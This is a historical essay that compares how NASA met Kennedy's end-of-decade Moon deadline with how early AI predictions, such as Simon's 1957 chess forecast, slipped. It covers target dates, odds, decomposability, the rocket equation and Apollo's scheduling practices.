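# The Apollo Moon landing and early AI predictions: why one schedule held and the others slipped

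## The Moon deadline and the AI predictions of the same years

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely "before this decade is out". The country then had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, all from one flight three weeks earlier, according to Wall's *Apollo 11*. Project Apollo put Neil Armstrong on the Moon on 20 July 1969, according to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, a little over five months before the decade ended.

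Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, was then a very young field. It dates from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 31 August 1955), which outlined a two-month study for ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Two years later, one program found proofs of mathematical theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and several played rudimentary chess.

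Some of the field's leaders gave dates on that basis. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, speaking for himself and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither happened in that time. Promoters of automatic translation expected useful systems within years, but in 1966 an advisory committee found no immediate prospect of one for general scientific text, and the US government stopped funding the work. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, but the ten years ended without them. In a single 1964 study, the RAND Corporation, an American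 research institute, asked panels of experts to date future advances in both space and automation.

### Forecasts, target dates and commitments

A forecast states when its author expects something to happen, ideally with a probability. A target date is one that managers choose to drive the work, even if they think the chance of meeting it is no better than even. In a letter to Kennedy signed by its administrator, James Webb, NASA (1962) gave late 1967 as its target for a landing. It rated the chance of meeting target dates set so far ahead "no better than fifty-fifty", but also forecast that the odds of landing within the decade were "excellent".

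Apollo had a deliberate margin of about two years between its internal target date and its public deadline. NASA's first estimates had pointed to 1967, but American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* credits Webb with suggesting that Kennedy promise the end of the decade instead, to leave time for unforeseen problems.

We can compare goals of different lengths by their slip ratio, which is the time a goal took divided by the time allowed for it. A ratio of 1 means the goal was met exactly on time. Kennedy's deadline allowed about 8.6 years and the landing took about 8.2, a ratio of 0.95. Simon's chess prediction allowed 10 years and took 39.5 to come true, a ratio of about 4. For a goal not yet met, we can calculate only a minimum ratio, which rises every year.

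Apollo's ratio depends on which target date is used. Measured from May 1961 against the late-1967 target, it is about 1.2. If Kennedy had announced 1967, people would now remember the landing as late, so Apollo counts as "on time" because of the date he chose. But 1.2 is still far below 4, so the choice of date cannot explain the whole difference.

Kennedy's sentence also differed from Simon's because it was a request for a commitment. Kennedy asked Congress for $531 million for the enlarged space programme in fiscal 1962 and estimated that it would need another $7 billion to $9 billion over the following five years. He said it would be better not to go at all than to go half way. A forecast supported the request. Logsdon recounts in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* that NASA could already say a landing was feasible by 1967, given approval and adequate funding.

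Simon made the chess prediction in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He introduced it with the words "I am willing to make the following predictions" and made three others, on mathematics, music and psychology. No agency was responsible for producing a chess champion by November 1967, and no one lost a contract when the prediction failed.

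People working toward a target date can change their plans to meet it. When a 1963 review suggested that the first landing might not come until 1971, NASA cut test flights from the schedule. A forecaster can only revise the forecast, as the mathematician I. J. Good did. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the arrival of such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Some of the gap between the Apollo and chess ratios may therefore exist because the Moon landing was managed to meet a date and computer chess was not.

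### What remained to be discovered

A goal is engineering-limited when its principles are known and the remaining work is design, building and testing. It is research-limited when it needs at least one discovery that nobody yet knows how to make.

The political scientist John Logsdon put Apollo firmly in the first class. In *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (1970), he wrote that Kennedy was dealing with "an engineering problem" that required no technological breakthroughs, only an extension of capabilities already under development or study. Logsdon was writing six months after the landing, when this was easy to believe. But the paper also quotes an April 1961 memorandum in which the rocket designer Wernher von Braun told the vice president that the job needed rockets ten times as powerful as the existing ones. That was a very large increase, but engineers could plan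 for it because it was a definite quantity.

The Dartmouth proposal contains nothing comparable. John McCarthy and his colleagues based their study on the "conjecture" that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought the main obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that used the capacity well. McCarthy was still making this point in 1977, in a remark that Muehlhauser (2016) traced for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. McCarthy said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. He estimated it would take five to 500 years.

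A goal limited by engineering can still be hard to reach. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* concludes that the Lunar Module, the craft that made the landing, set the pace of the whole programme because its designers had basic technical hurdles to overcome. A workable test of whether a goal is engineering-limited is whether somebody could have listed, at the start, the tasks that would achieve it. Several groups had written such a list for the Moon landing before Kennedy spoke, but nobody could write one for a thinking machine.

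The distinction is useful only when applied before the result is known, because calling a goal research-limited on the grounds that it came in late explains nothing. The people involved did not agree on the label at the time. Simon held in 1957 that researchers already had "the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving, meaning the use of rules of thumb where no sure procedure exists, and that any large high-speed computer could be programmed to show intuition and learning. Someone who believed that would expect the remaining work to be mostly programming, and ten years was not an absurd estimate for it. The mistake about the date seems to be, at least in part, a mistake about which kind of goal it was.

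### Four explanations, and what would count against each

The four usual explanations for Apollo meeting its deadline are known physics, a problem that could be divided into parts, concentrated funding and political will. A goal that had one of these advantages and was still met late would show that the advantage is not sufficient, while a goal met on time without it would show that it is not necessary. A single case of either kind would weaken the explanation but not refute it, because luck also affects timing.

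Known physics means that the relevant scientific principles (those of biology, for a medical goal) were settled before anyone set the date. Soviet engineers worked with the same physics, but their giant Moon rocket, the N1, never launched successfully. Known physics was therefore not sufficient, though the Soviet effort also lacked other things, and in late 1962 it still had no commitment to a landing. The opposite case would be a goal that needed a discovery and was still met on time, but very few discoveries were given a date in advance. Some support for this explanation comes from outside spaceflight. In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill summarises an argument by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson that research is most likely to solve a social problem decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists, as one does for vaccines but not for the teaching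 of reading.

Decomposability is how far a goal can be split into parts that separate teams can specify, build and test, with known connections between them. Apollo could be split this way. After NASA chose its route to the Moon in July 1962, as Abbey (2019) describes in *50th Anniversary of Apollo 11*, it could develop a mother ship and a lander as two spacecraft while other teams built the rocket and the launch site. A project whose parts all passed their tests but failed to work together would count against decomposability as the reason a schedule holds. So would a goal that one small group reached on schedule through a single insight. Decomposability is hard to separate from known physics because the two tend to occur together, since nobody can specify the parts of a thing without knowing how the whole works. However, planners can still divide a programme into work packages with no assurance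 that the packages add up to the goal.

The concentration of funding matters as much as the amount. Apollo had one funder, and Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) add in *Public R&D and social challenges* that the funder was also the user, so no market had to accept the result. Money would be a weaker explanation if a well-funded programme with one sponsor and one deadline missed it by decades, or if scattered groups on small budgets reached a goal by its date. The evidence from Apollo itself is mixed. The programme could not have existed without the billions, yet NASA judges it unlikely that more money, in 1962 or at any other time, would have delivered the Lunar Module sooner.

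Political will was the favourite explanation in July 1969. One journalist, whom Logsdon quotes, took the landing as proof that a nation can reach the most monumental goals "where there is a will to do so". Of the four explanations, this is the easiest to make unfalsifiable, because one can always say that a failed programme's leaders did not want it enough. To test it, one has to judge will by things that can be checked before the outcome: budgets requested and voted, formal priority, and survival through a change of president. Apollo passes this test, since it received the government's highest priority rating in April 1962, which put it first in line for materials, and it continued after Kennedy's death. Enthusiasm for space had little to do with it. Kennedy told Webb in November 1962, "I'm not that interested in space", and wanted the landing because the Soviet Union had made space a test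 of the two systems. A goal that kept its priority year after year and still missed its deadline would count against this explanation, as would one achieved on time while no government cared about it.

Logsdon listed four conditions for another decision like Apollo. One is technical, high confidence at the outset that the goal is feasible. The other three are political: enough prior debate, a crisis to force the choice, and leaders able to use that crisis. These are conditions for starting such a programme with a good chance of success, which is different from keeping it on schedule. Logsdon allowed that the combination might have been a once-in-a-generation accident.

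### One success against several remembered failures

Comparing Apollo with the AI predictions gives only weak evidence about why one schedule held and the others slipped. Apollo had all four advantages. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI predictions had none. A goal could then need any of fifteen combinations of advantages to arrive on time (any one of the four, any two, any three, or all of them), and each combination fits the record equally well. Adding more failed AI predictions of the same type does not narrow the possibilities, because each one repeats an observation already made.

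People also tend to remember the most striking cases. Even if half of all engineering-limited goals and half of all research-limited goals were met on time, a person who remembered only the grandest success and the most embarrassing misses could still recall Apollo as the success and the AI predictions as the misses.

There is good evidence that something like this has happened to the AI record. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no date for machines of human ability, and suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write their views down. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected such machines to take more than fifty years and only 27% expected them within twenty. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising average human intelligence in "three to eight years", the most extravagant quotation of the period, but Minsky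 denied ever saying it. The sample shrinks further because long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. In Simon's list, for example, people retell the chess prediction because it has a clear answer, while the prediction that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements", hardly has one.

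The record on Apollo's side has been filtered in the same way. Foray and colleagues complain that people debating research policy show little awareness of any government programme of this type except Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Even part of Kennedy's speech has been largely forgotten. He also asked for $23 million to speed up work on a nuclear rocket called Rover, which had the same president, agency and Congress behind it as Apollo. Rover had no deadline to miss, but it never flew, and few people have heard of it.

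The cases that follow are more useful evidence because each had some of Apollo's advantages but not others. Computer chess had completely known rules but no national programme behind it. Machine translation and Japan's Fifth Generation project had government money, and the Japanese project also had a fixed term, but nobody knew how to make a machine understand language. The American campaign to cure cancer had funds and presidential backing but lacked the necessary biological knowledge. Plans to land people on Mars or return them to the Moon could draw on the physics that Apollo used, but they had far less steady funding and political will.

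## How NASA arrived at a date for the Moon landing, 1958 to 1962

American planners proposed several dates for a Moon landing before Kennedy did. The first came from the armed services and were too early. In April 1958, six months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division proposed to land a man on the Moon by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. Engineers normally finished research before starting development, but the division hoped to save time by doing both at once. The same year, Wernher von Braun's Army rocket team proposed a landing by August 1966, or by July 1965 if the country did without a backup vehicle.

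The Army's Project Horizon of 1959 was even more ambitious. Its planners expected cargo to reach the Moon in January 1965 and a crew in April, and they wanted a 12-man outpost by November 1966, at a total cost of $6 billion. Building the outpost would take 149 launches, more than five a month, of the Saturn, a large rocket that von Braun was then developing. Logsdon, who described these plans in a history of Kennedy's decision, noted a decade later that even five Saturn launches a year was more than normal.

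Nobody approved any of these plans, so their dates never had a proper test, and a fairer comparison is the time each one allowed between approval and landing. The Air Force allowed 7.7 years, von Braun about eight, and Horizon less than six. Apollo took 8.2 years from Kennedy's speech, with a head start because engineers had already spent years on its rockets by 1961. Even so, the plans' durations were much closer to Apollo's than their costs were. Logsdon put the price of Apollo at $24 billion, sixteen times what the Air Force wanted for a landing and four times what the Army wanted for a landing and a base. The two errors are connected, since nobody could have landed a crew in 7.7 years on a sixteenth of the money.

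Logsdon suggests that the services were over-optimistic because they were trying to win support for their projects. General Bernard Schriever, who commanded the Ballistic Missile Division, later recalled that "we had no military arguments" for going to the Moon and that the Air Force wanted a goal to give the space effort a focus. The Army needed a military use for the Saturn rocket because the Pentagon's director of research intended to cancel it for lack of one. NASA, which took over human spaceflight in August 1958, only had to choose a sensible technical goal to follow Project Mercury, its programme to put the first American in orbit. Its planners worked in slow committees that often disagreed, and their estimates were more cautious.

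The contrast is a little too simple, because NASA also had something to sell. In 1959 George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, urged colleagues to adopt the Moon as their long-range goal, partly "because this approach will be easier to sell", according to Logsdon's later essay *Project Apollo*.

### NASA's own estimates

NASA's long-range plan of December 1959 placed a Moon landing "beyond 1970". The planners who set this late date assumed that NASA's spending would peak at about $1.6 billion in 1967, roughly a third of the agency's actual budget for that year.

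In January 1961 Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, asked a group under Low to work out how much a landing would cost and how long it would take. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, the group found that NASA needed to send 27 to 36 tonnes out of Earth's gravity, while the Saturn C-2, the rocket in NASA's budget request, could send only 7 or 8. NASA could either build a much larger rocket called Nova, which was little more than a concept, or launch several C-2s and refuel in orbit, which the group expected to be possible by 1967 or 1968. Low's report of 7 February concluded that a landing required no "invention or breakthrough" and could take place between 1968 and 1971.

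The group was much less accurate about cost. It estimated about $7 billion, less than a third of the eventual bill. Two months earlier, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers had put a landing at $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the first Apollo flights. That was too high, but by a smaller factor than the group's estimate was too low. In his NASA memoir, *Project Apollo*, Seamans remembers the cabinet sighing at the figures. Eisenhower said he was not about to "hock his jewels" to send men to the Moon.

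The target date quickly moved earlier once more money seemed possible. In March 1961 Seamans told Webb that extra funds would bring the landing forward from 1973 to 1970. On 12 April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin in orbit, and eight days later Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space project that the United States could win. NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, gave Johnson the agency's answer on 22 April. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, he estimated that the existing plan would cost $22.3 billion over ten years, with a landing between 1970 and 1975. An accelerated plan for a landing in about 1967 would cost $33.7 billion. Both totals covered everything NASA did, and Dryden attributed most of the difference to paying for the programme in a shorter time.

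NASA brought its date forward by at least three years in about a month because it thought it could ask for more money. There had been no technical discovery in that time. Planners can offer a choice of dates at different prices only if they know roughly what the money would buy.

Other estimates from that spring gave similar dates. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that the United States could conceivably be the first to land, by 1966 or 1967. Von Braun wrote to Johnson the next day that an all-out crash programme could do it in 1967 or 1968, and Webb gave the same two years at a meeting on 3 May. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates drew on overlapping studies and Johnson was openly pressing for an ambitious answer. Webb, the least comfortable of the three, told the meeting that a landing would first require "plenty of new answers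 or ideas" from science. In Logsdon's account, he would have preferred to wait for a fuller study.

Seamans had set up a study group under William Fleming on 2 May, but it reported on 16 June, three weeks after Kennedy announced the deadline. Its report, *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing* (Fleming 1961), gave a "first cut" at the tasks and timing for designing and building the equipment, preparing the crews, and collecting the scientific data that the designers needed. Saturn C-1 rockets would put crews into Earth orbit in late 1964, a larger Saturn would send them around the Moon in late 1965, and a Nova would launch the landing mission in 1967. *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, counts 167 flights in this plan before the first landing, including those of smaller rockets. The group concluded that a first attempt in 1967 was "not unreasonable" given a "truly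 determined" national effort.

Some of the plan's main details were wrong. Fleming had little time and assumed that one huge rocket, Nova, would send a spacecraft straight to the lunar surface. A second committee, under Bruce Lundin, studied ways of joining spacecraft in orbit and favoured assembling the mission near Earth from two or three Saturn launches. In 1962 NASA instead chose to have a lander separate from its mother ship in orbit around the Moon. It never built Nova, but it kept the 1967 target. An estimate based on a list of tasks can apparently hold even when several of the tasks later change, provided that the replacements are about as hard as the originals.

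### Why Kennedy did not say 1967

Webb and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had used the phrase "before the end of this decade" in a joint memorandum to Johnson on 8 May, which Kennedy approved two days later. But NASA budgeted for a landing in 1967, and the first draft of Kennedy's speech apparently named that year. Politics may also have influenced the choice of 1967. American Spacecraft cites an interview with Seamans as evidence that American leaders expected the Soviet Union to attempt something spectacular that year, the fiftieth anniversary of its revolution.

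NASA had learned from Mercury how hard it was to meet a distant target. Mercury was supposed to put an American in orbit in 1961, but its only crewed flight before the speech was suborbital, and no American reached orbit until February 1962. According to Seamans, about 55% of NASA missions in the early 1960s achieved all their stated objectives, so a schedule that allowed for no failed flights would have been very unlikely to hold.

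Webb's suggestion of the end of the decade added two years, or about 30%, to the time available. There is no sign that anyone calculated this margin from earlier delays, and the end of a decade is a natural date to pick in a speech. Apollo later used about 19 of the 24 months, so a margin of one year would not have been enough. The later public date put Kennedy at little disadvantage in the race with the Soviet Union, because NASA kept scheduling the work for 1967.

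### What engineers could calculate in 1961

For Apollo, "known physics" meant that engineers could calculate the size of the job before they built anything. The Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had derived the fundamental laws of rocketry by 1898. The most important of them is the rocket equation:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed that the rocket has to make, and vₑ is the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine. The rocket's mass is m₀ before the engine fires and m₁ after it has burned its propellant, and ln is the natural logarithm. Engineers call m₀ / m₁ the mass ratio. Rearranged, the equation gives the mass ratio that a manoeuvre requires:

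m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

A spacecraft in low Earth orbit has to gain about 3.1 km/s to reach the Moon. An engine burning hydrogen and oxygen expels its exhaust at about 4.1 km/s. The mass ratio is therefore e^(3.1 / 4.1), or about 2.1, so a little over half of the mass in orbit has to be propellant. To send 30 tonnes to the Moon, including the empty rocket stage, NASA would have to put about 64 tonnes into Earth orbit.

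Kerosene engines have a lower exhaust speed, about 3 km/s in a vacuum, which in the same calculation raises the mass ratio to about 2.8 and the mass in orbit to about 84 tonnes. In December 1959 a committee under Abe Silverstein, NASA's director of space flight development, chose hydrogen for the Saturn's upper stages. The hydrogen–oxygen combination was still untested and required new engines and fuel-handling equipment, but engineers could already calculate its advantage. Logsdon thinks that without this decision experts would probably not have told Kennedy in 1961 that a landing was possible by 1967.

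Engineers could apply the rocket equation to each leg of the journey, working backwards from the capsule that had to return to Earth. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that Fleming's group calculated that the final approach to the lunar surface needed a stage weighing 43 tonnes, of which 85% was propellant. Von Braun used the same kind of reasoning to estimate Soviet capability in his letter to Johnson. He started from a Soviet rocket that could put 14,000 pounds into Earth orbit and estimated that it could land at most 1,400 pounds on the Moon, enough for a radio transmitter but not for a rocket to bring a man home. Both countries would need a new and much larger launcher, so von Braun rated the American chance of landing a crew first as "excellent".

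Engineers knew from the physics what their tests had to achieve, but they had to run the tests to find out whether a fuel tank would be light enough or an engine would burn steadily. They also could not calculate from the rocket equation how long anything would take to build.

### What NASA already had, and what nobody knew

By May 1961, NASA already had work under way that could contribute to a Moon landing. It was developing two large engines. The F-1 burned kerosene and was designed for 1.5 million pounds of thrust, more than four times that of the whole Atlas missile that was to put Mercury astronauts in orbit. The J-2, for upper stages, burned hydrogen and was designed for 200,000 pounds. Von Braun's team, which had moved from the Army to NASA in 1960, was building the Saturn C-1, whose first stage used eight smaller engines. Three companies had spent six months designing Apollo spacecraft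 under study contracts worth $250,000 each. One of them, Martin, assigned almost 300 people and spent about $3 million. In January, NASA had also chosen a contractor for Surveyor, a probe that would land gently on the Moon and examine the ground. Another probe, Ranger, was to photograph the surface before crashing into it.

The F-1 engine mattered most for the date. Seamans told Webb in March 1961 that the first landings depended on it, and large engines take a long time to develop. If NASA had started work on the F-1 only after Kennedy's speech, it would probably have had to add years to its estimates.

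Much was still unknown. No instrument had yet worked on the lunar surface, so engineers did not know what a lander would stand on. Webb and McNamara described knowledge of the space environment, including radiation from the sun, as "very meager". The longest human spaceflight, Gagarin's, had lasted 89 minutes, and NASA wanted an Apollo spacecraft that could fly for 14 days. No one had brought two spacecraft together in orbit. Some theorists had predicted that a blunt capsule like Mercury's would overheat when it entered the atmosphere at the higher speed of a return from the Moon, though experiments at NASA's Ames laboratory indicated that it would not.

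These gaps did not make the landing research-limited, because in each case somebody could say how to get the answer: land a probe, measure the radiation, fly for a day and then for a week. NASA could schedule such steps and pay for them, and the May memorandum asked for another $63 million for uncrewed lunar exploration. But NASA could not know whether the answers would be favourable. If the ground had been too soft to bear a lander, or a week of weightlessness had disabled the crew, the designers would have needed another solution and perhaps a discovery. Low's statement that no breakthrough was necessary was therefore a judgement about risk, and Webb's remark about new answers shows that he, as NASA's administrator, was less sure of it.

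NASA kept its options open, which was expensive but meant that the date did not depend on any single design working. The May plan included both liquid-fuel and solid-fuel versions of the big rocket's first stage, and NASA would choose between them when its engineers knew more. The plan also left the route to the Moon undecided.

### Webb's letter of October 1962

On a tour of NASA centres in 1962, Kennedy asked what it would take to land a year earlier than planned. NASA sent a reply, signed by Webb, on 29 October that gave the cost of meeting each of three target dates.

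| Target date | NASA funds, fiscal 1963 | NASA funds, fiscal 1964 | What the date required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 | $3.7 billion | $6.2 billion | A vigorous effort, but not a crash programme |
| Mid-1967 | $4.1 billion | $6.2 billion | An extra $427 million early in fiscal 1963 |
| Late 1966 | $4.6 billion | $7.0 billion | A high-risk crash programme, costing 10–15% more in fiscal 1965 to 1967 as well |

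Saving the first six months would cost $427 million. Saving another six would cost about $1.3 billion more over the two years, roughly three times as much, with further costs afterwards. To save that time, contractors would have to work double and triple shifts, test all the stages of the rocket at once and develop alternative versions of the same components. Even then, the schedule would leave no room for a significant failure in a test or a flight.

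The estimated cost of a landing in late 1966 may also have been too low. Webb warned that the figure was preliminary and did not rest on detailed plans. NASA later thought that extra money would probably not have delivered the Lunar Module any sooner, which suggests that Kennedy could not have achieved a 1966 landing however much he spent.

The most useful part of the letter is the pair of odds quoted earlier, "no better than fifty-fifty" for the target date and "excellent" for the decade. A bare statement that men will land in 1967 could mean that 1967 is the earliest possible year, that a landing is as likely before it as after it, or that a later landing would be a surprise. People who hear the same date can therefore make very different plans. Webb's odds rule out the last meaning and show how the chances improve with time.

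The target was also demanding. Under the schedule NASA was using in 1962, a crew could attempt a landing no earlier than the second half of 1967. To land by the end of that year, NASA would have needed almost everything before the attempt to go right and the attempt itself to succeed. The true chance was probably well below one half, which is consistent with "no better than fifty-fifty."

If "excellent" meant 90% and the chance of a landing by the end of 1967 was at most 50%, Webb was giving at least a 40% chance to a landing in 1968 or 1969. The budget office could use that to plan for two more years of spending, and Kennedy could see that a landing in those years would not mean the programme had failed. The forecast also assumed that Congress would provide the $3.7 billion and $6.2 billion. If Congress had cut those sums, a late landing would have been weak evidence about NASA's judgement.

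The letter has faults as a forecast. Readers could have taken "excellent" to mean anything from 75% to 99%, and "no better than" sets an upper limit without giving an estimate. Webb also had a reason to give low odds, because calling the target a coin toss would give him an excuse if he missed it. The result is not enough to judge whether the odds were right. The landing came in July 1969, between Webb's two dates, but that could easily have happened even if the true chance of making the decade had been only 60%.

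## How Apollo kept the date, 1962 to 1969

NASA's planners changed the expected date of the first landing at least nine times between 1961 and 1968, moving it earlier almost as often as later. *The Journey to Tranquility Base* (tgangale1, 2019), by a former manager of Air Force satellite projects, traces the date through the agency's internal schedules. Some of the schedules don't specify which flight would attempt the landing, so a few of the dates below are inferences from the order of the missions.

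| Date of schedule | First landing expected | Margin before the end of 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1961 | Mid-1967 | 30 months |
| June 1962 (a deliberately conservative study) | October 1968 | 14 months |
| October 1962 | October 1967 | 26 months |
| September 1963 | March 1968 | 21 months |
| October 1963 | October 1968 | 14 months |
| March 1964 | July 1968 | 17 months |
| July 1964, unchanged to the end of 1966 | March 1968 | 21 months |
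| May 1967 | October 1968 | 14 months |
| November 1967 | December 1969 | None |
| January 1968 | July 1969 | 5 months |

Apollo's managers kept the deadline of the end of 1969 but changed nearly everything else, including the route, the number of test flights and the order of the missions. Their schedule was less fixed than von Braun implied when he once called a development schedule "the holy gospel of the project" (Bilstein, 1974, *The Saturn Management Concept*).

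### The route through lunar orbit

At the end of 1961 NASA was still considering the two routes its committees had studied: direct ascent with a Nova rocket, and Earth orbit rendezvous, in which one Saturn would refuel another that would then leave for the Moon. On either route, the crew would land in the same heavy craft that had to bring them back through the Earth's atmosphere.

The engineer John Houbolt kept arguing to Seamans for a third method, lunar orbit rendezvous, even after NASA's studies had favoured direct flight. In this method, the main craft stays in orbit around the Moon while two of the three astronauts go down in a small lander. They return in the lander's upper half, which the crew abandons before flying home in the main craft.

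The rocket equation shows why this saves so much mass. Landing from lunar orbit takes a change in speed of about 2 km/s, and climbing back takes about the same. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the mass ratio for the round trip is e^(4/3), or about 3.8. Each tonne that goes down and comes back therefore requires 3.8 tonnes in lunar orbit, not counting tanks or engines. The capsule that could survive the return to Earth weighed about 5.5 tonnes, so leaving it in orbit saved about 15 tonnes there and far more on the launch pad. A single Saturn V, which NASA then called the C-5, could launch the whole mission.

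The drawback was that two astronauts would have no way home if they failed to find and join the main craft. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, opposed the idea, and his dispute with NASA was one reason the White House looked closely at Apollo in late 1962. NASA reduced the danger by practising rendezvous close to Earth during Project Gemini, its series of two-man flights in 1965 and 1966.

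Lunar orbit rendezvous also had the earliest projected landing date. On 14 June 1962, Douglas Lord and Arthur Rudolf of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight compared the three routes using the same cautious assumptions. They expected a landing in October 1968 by lunar orbit rendezvous, in January 1969 by Earth orbit rendezvous, and in February 1970 by direct ascent, because Nova would take longer to develop. NASA chose lunar orbit rendezvous the following month.

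The landing came nine months after Lord and Rudolf's date. With the same delay, Earth orbit rendezvous would have put a crew on the Moon in October 1969, and direct ascent in November 1970. This is only a rough estimate, since nobody knows what problems Nova would have had, but it suggests that NASA could have missed the deadline by choosing direct ascent, even with the same physics, money and presidents.

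### Dividing the work

The new route gave each craft a narrower job. The lander never had to fly through air, so its designers could make it light and fragile. North American Aviation, which had been designing the command module since late 1961, no longer had to make it land on the Moon. According to American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*, the company now had to add a way to dock with the lander and move two astronauts across. North American also built the service module, which held the main engine and supplies, while Grumman built the lunar module.

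NASA divided the work on the Saturn V in a similar way. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, Boeing built the first stage, North American the second and Douglas the third, while Rocketdyne made the engines and IBM the instruments. More than 500 contractors worked on Apollo as a whole. The complete vehicle had about six million parts: three million in the rocket, two million in the command and service modules, and one million in the lunar module. If one part in a thousand had failed, the crew would have faced 6,000 failures.

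Engineers could work on these pieces separately because they kept only the essential connections between them and defined each one in a formal document. NASA counts only 36 wires between the lunar module and the command and service modules. About 100 ran between the spacecraft and the rocket, most of them for detecting emergencies. After the landing, George Low, who had moved to NASA's spacecraft centre in Houston, wrote in an essay in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that one person could understand the whole connection between rocket and spacecraft and work out the effects of a change on either side. He guessed that with ten times as many wires, the job would have taken a hundred or even a thousand times as many people.

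Weight was harder to control than wiring, because the Saturn rocket had to lift every kilogram that the lander gained. NASA therefore needed someone with authority over the whole vehicle who could refuse changes. Between June 1967 and July 1969, a board of senior managers met 90 times and considered 1,697 changes to the spacecraft, including one to a piece of plastic inside an astronaut's pen. It rejected 356, after lower-level reviews had removed many others.

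The European Launcher Development Organisation also divided a rocket into stages, which different countries built. In 1969, the year of the Moon landing, its launcher failed again. The historian Stephen Johnson points out in *The Secret of Apollo* that the organisation lacked authority over the work and had adopted American management methods only haphazardly. Its engineers worked with the same physics as NASA's and could divide the problem in much the same way. Being able to divide a problem seems to help a schedule only when someone controls how the parts connect.

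### Finding the critical path

A project's critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and it sets the earliest possible finish. Suppose a lander takes 70 months to build, a rocket takes 60, and the two then need six months of joint tests. The critical path runs through the lander and takes 76 months. Finishing the rocket five months sooner would not change the project's finish date. Each month saved on the lander would bring that date forward by a month, for up to ten months, at which point the rocket would be just as critical.

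Managers of a project with thousands of tasks cannot find this chain by eye. NASA used PERT, which the US Navy had developed in the 1950s for its Polaris missile. An IBM manual, *PERT*, describes the procedure. Planners draw milestones as boxes or circles and connect them with arrows that represent activities. They estimate each activity's duration, and the path through the network that takes the most time is the critical path.

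At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, where von Braun's team managed the Saturn, the PERT network covered 90,000 key events in 800 groups. Technicians in factories across the country recorded their progress on computer cards and tapes. According to American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn*, managers could use the results to work out how, say, a faulty exhaust line in a test in California would affect a launch from Florida. In 1964 von Braun called PERT the best source available on the state of the hardware.

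It was very expensive, its information was often out of date, and people could adjust their entries to hide real problems. Marshall stopped using it at about the time of the first Saturn V flight in November 1967, and managed the last 20 months before the landing, when the schedule was tightest, without it. Marshall's managers also had a control room lined with charts of each part's progress. Arthur Rudolph, who ran the Saturn V office, insisted that every chart carry the name of the person responsible for it, so that his staff knew whom to telephone when a valve failed. Knowing what was delaying the programme clearly mattered, but the computer network may have mattered less than its fame suggests.

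### The 1963 review and all-up testing

In October 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, issued a schedule that put the first landing in October 1967. The date did not change for the next eight months, although the work was falling behind. Holmes resigned in June 1963 after a long dispute with Webb. His replacement was George Mueller, a vice president of Space Technology Laboratories, which had worked on Air Force missiles.

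Mueller ordered a review at once. The first crewed Apollo flight had already slipped from the second quarter of 1965 to the fourth, and it soon slipped into 1966. According to NASA, Mueller calculated that at the actual pace of work in September 1963, the first landing might not come until 1971. NASA's planners were still scheduling it for 1968, based on the total time the remaining steps were supposed to take.

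Mueller responded by cutting the number of test flights. Von Braun's engineers had always tested a rocket one stage at a time. They first flew a live lower stage with ballast in place of the upper ones, then added a live second stage, and so on. If a flight failed, they knew the newest part was probably to blame. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, a memorandum of 31 October 1963, Mueller told NASA's centres to fly "all-up" as early as possible, which meant the first Saturn V would carry three live stages and a complete spacecraft.

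The memorandum also cancelled the crewed flights planned for the Saturn I, the smaller rocket that von Braun's team was already flying. For the Saturn V, the official schedule still showed six uncrewed flights before the first crew, but Mueller told planners to prepare to put a crew on the third rocket if the first two flights succeeded. He also set delivery dates early enough for rockets to fly several months ahead of the official schedule, because he wanted a schedule with "a good probability of being met or exceeded".

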